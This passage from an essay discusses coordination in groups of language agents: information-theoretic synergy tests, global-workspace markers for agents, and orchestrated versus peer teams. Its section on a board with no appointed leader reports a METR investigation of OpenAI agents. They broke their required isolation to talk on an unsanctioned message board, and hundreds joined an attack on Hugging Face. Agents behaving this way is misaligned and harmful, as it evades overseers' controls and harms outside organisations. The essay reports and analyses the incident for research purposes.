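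Riedl looks for information that agents provide together and not separately. Suppose two agents each guess high or low at random, and the next total is too high exactly when their guesses differ. Knowing one guess is no help in predicting that total, but knowing both settles it. The pair then provides one bit of information, the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, that neither agent provides alone. This is called synergy, and Riedl uses three tests for it:

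- **The group against its members.** This test asks whether the group's current error, the gap between its total and the target, predicts its next error better than the members' guesses do when their separate contributions are added up.
- **Pairs.** For every two agents, it measures how much of the information about their next guesses comes only from combining their current ones.
- **Trios.** It measures whether three agents together predict the group's next error better than the best-predicting two of them.

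The score on the first test is

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

Here *V*ₜ is the group's error in round *t*, *X*ₖ,ₜ is how far agent *k*'s guess was from an equal share of the target, and *I* is the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. If the group's error provides 0.6 bits about the next error and three agents' guesses provide 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the score is 0.2, a sign of synergy. If all three agents behaved identically, the group's error would provide no more information than any one guess. With 0.5 bits each, the score would be 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. This test can therefore miss synergy when agents overlap, which is one reason for having the other tests.

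Riedl also repeats the tests on scrambled data. Shuffling which agent made which guess removes any stable roles, while shifting the agents' guesses in time relative to one another removes their responses to each other. Comparing the scores from the scrambled and original data shows whether the group depended on either.

The main experiments used groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents and three sets of instructions. Groups given only the rules of the game showed strong synergy over time but little alignment on the target. Giving each agent a persona, with a name, an occupation and a personality, produced stable differences between the agents. Also telling them to think about what the other agents might do made these differences complement each other in pursuit of the target.

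The rules had already given every agent the shared goal, so none of these instructions created it. The last instruction helped the agents contribute to that goal in ways that fitted together. The result for the plain instructions is just as important, because it shows that a group can be more than its members by this measure without working effectively toward a purpose. For example, agents that swing between too high and too low can form a complicated pattern that no single agent's behavior explains.

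No agent in the game sees the whole, so the complementary groups are an example of coordination without a leader. They still rely on a central part that adds up the guesses and announces "too high" or "too low", much as the travel system's budget part compared a running total with a limit. This part does no strategic reasoning, but the agents couldn't coordinate without it. Riedl doesn't claim that groups beat individuals, and at this game they wouldn't. An agent playing alone could find any number from 1 to 100 in at most seven guesses by halving the range each time. In a separate experiment with different group sizes, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8 per cent.

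### A board with no appointed leader

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were each supposed to work in isolation during a cybersecurity test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied the messages and many of the agents' records. Several agents soon became leaders, though nobody had appointed them. One organised much of the early work and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. The agents also invented rules for claiming a job, pausing it and vetoing a plan. These often worked, but some agents ignored them, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. The incident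 shows that a large group can divide up work and pursue a common project for days without an appointed coordinator. It doesn't show that such a group can do without coordinators altogether, since some agents took on the role. Many of the agents also had the same objective before they made contact, so they didn't need to use the board to agree on one. METR couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

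### Are language agents close to having a workspace?

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents come close to having a global workspace. Their argument is about consciousness, but their claim about how the agents are designed can be assessed separately. A language agent, in their sense, is a language model inside a larger program that stores memories, retrieves them and makes plans, mostly in ordinary text. That text looks like a workspace because each process can add to it and use what the others have written.

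*Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (2026) assesses systems on six markers: a shared state, several independent contributors and users, a process that selects what enters, limited capacity, contents that persist until deliberately changed, and selection that depends on a goal. For OpenAI's GPT models without any added software, it finds partial evidence of the first three, weak evidence of limited capacity, and no persistence or separate goal. Adding tools and a memory raises the ratings for persistence and dependence on a goal to partial. The ratings are inferences from the general design of transformers, and they were published six months before experiments on Claude's J-space found a small capacity.

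So the claim has some merit, but ordinary language agents fall short on two of the four conditions for a workspace. One is that the modules must be specialised. A program often creates its "planner" and its "critic" by calling the same model with different instructions, and *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers* rightly doesn't count these as separate unless they have different information or different effects. The travel system's flight agent and budget agent would count as separate if only the flight agent could search for fares and only the budget agent could approve spending.

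The other is limited capacity. A text of 200,000 tokens can hold the details of the whole trip many times over, so the traveller's request, the fares and the dog don't have to compete for a place. The system may drop the oldest text when it runs out of room, but it does this regardless of importance, so it might delete the request and keep forty hotel reviews.

Both gaps are easy to fill. A developer could give the agents different tools and a single line that all of them read, with a competition to decide what goes on it. Yu, Zhao and colleagues have built something very similar. "Close" is therefore a fair description of how much engineering remains, but a less fair one of how today's agents work, because a store that admits almost everything doesn't have to select what matters. A workspace would give language agents a better shared medium, which could operate with or without an orchestrator.

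### A coordinator can help without being necessary for purpose

An orchestrator is sometimes worth having. It helped most on financial analysis, which divides into separate investigations, and it caught more mistakes than peers did. But in the same finance test, teams of peers succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.1 per cent for orchestrated teams. If agents needed a coordinator to act for a purpose, the teams of peers should have lacked a common direction, yet their success rate was only about two percentage points lower.

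Someone who thinks purpose does need a central controller could reasonably reply that the peers aren't a fair test, because each of them already has one inside. Every agent in these experiments is itself a goal-directed system. It receives the task, chooses its own steps and changes them when something goes wrong. Anthropic found that telling an agent when a tool had failed and letting it adapt worked surprisingly well. Even if a group of agents performs better with a coordinator, that would not show whether each agent has a central controller of its own.

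The same reply also means that orchestrators don't support the single-part claim. If the workers are already goal-directed, the success of an orchestrated team shows how to organise agents that already have purposes, but it can't show that central direction is what makes a system purposeful. Even the single agent's clear win at Minecraft supports only the integration requirement. Keeping closely connected facts in one history worked better than dividing them among several, but that history is a text that the whole network reads, and the experiment doesn't show which part of the network, if any, was in charge.

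Researchers could still learn where a team's purpose is located by comparing agents if they changed the goal partway through. Kim and colleagues gave every team a fixed task. Suppose instead that the host's email about the video call reaches only one agent after the team has begun work. An orchestrated team should change course only if the orchestrator finds out. Among peers or agents that share a board, any agent that receives the news should be able to stop the flight agent from buying a ticket. Researchers could then remove one agent at a time and see whether the rest still change course together.
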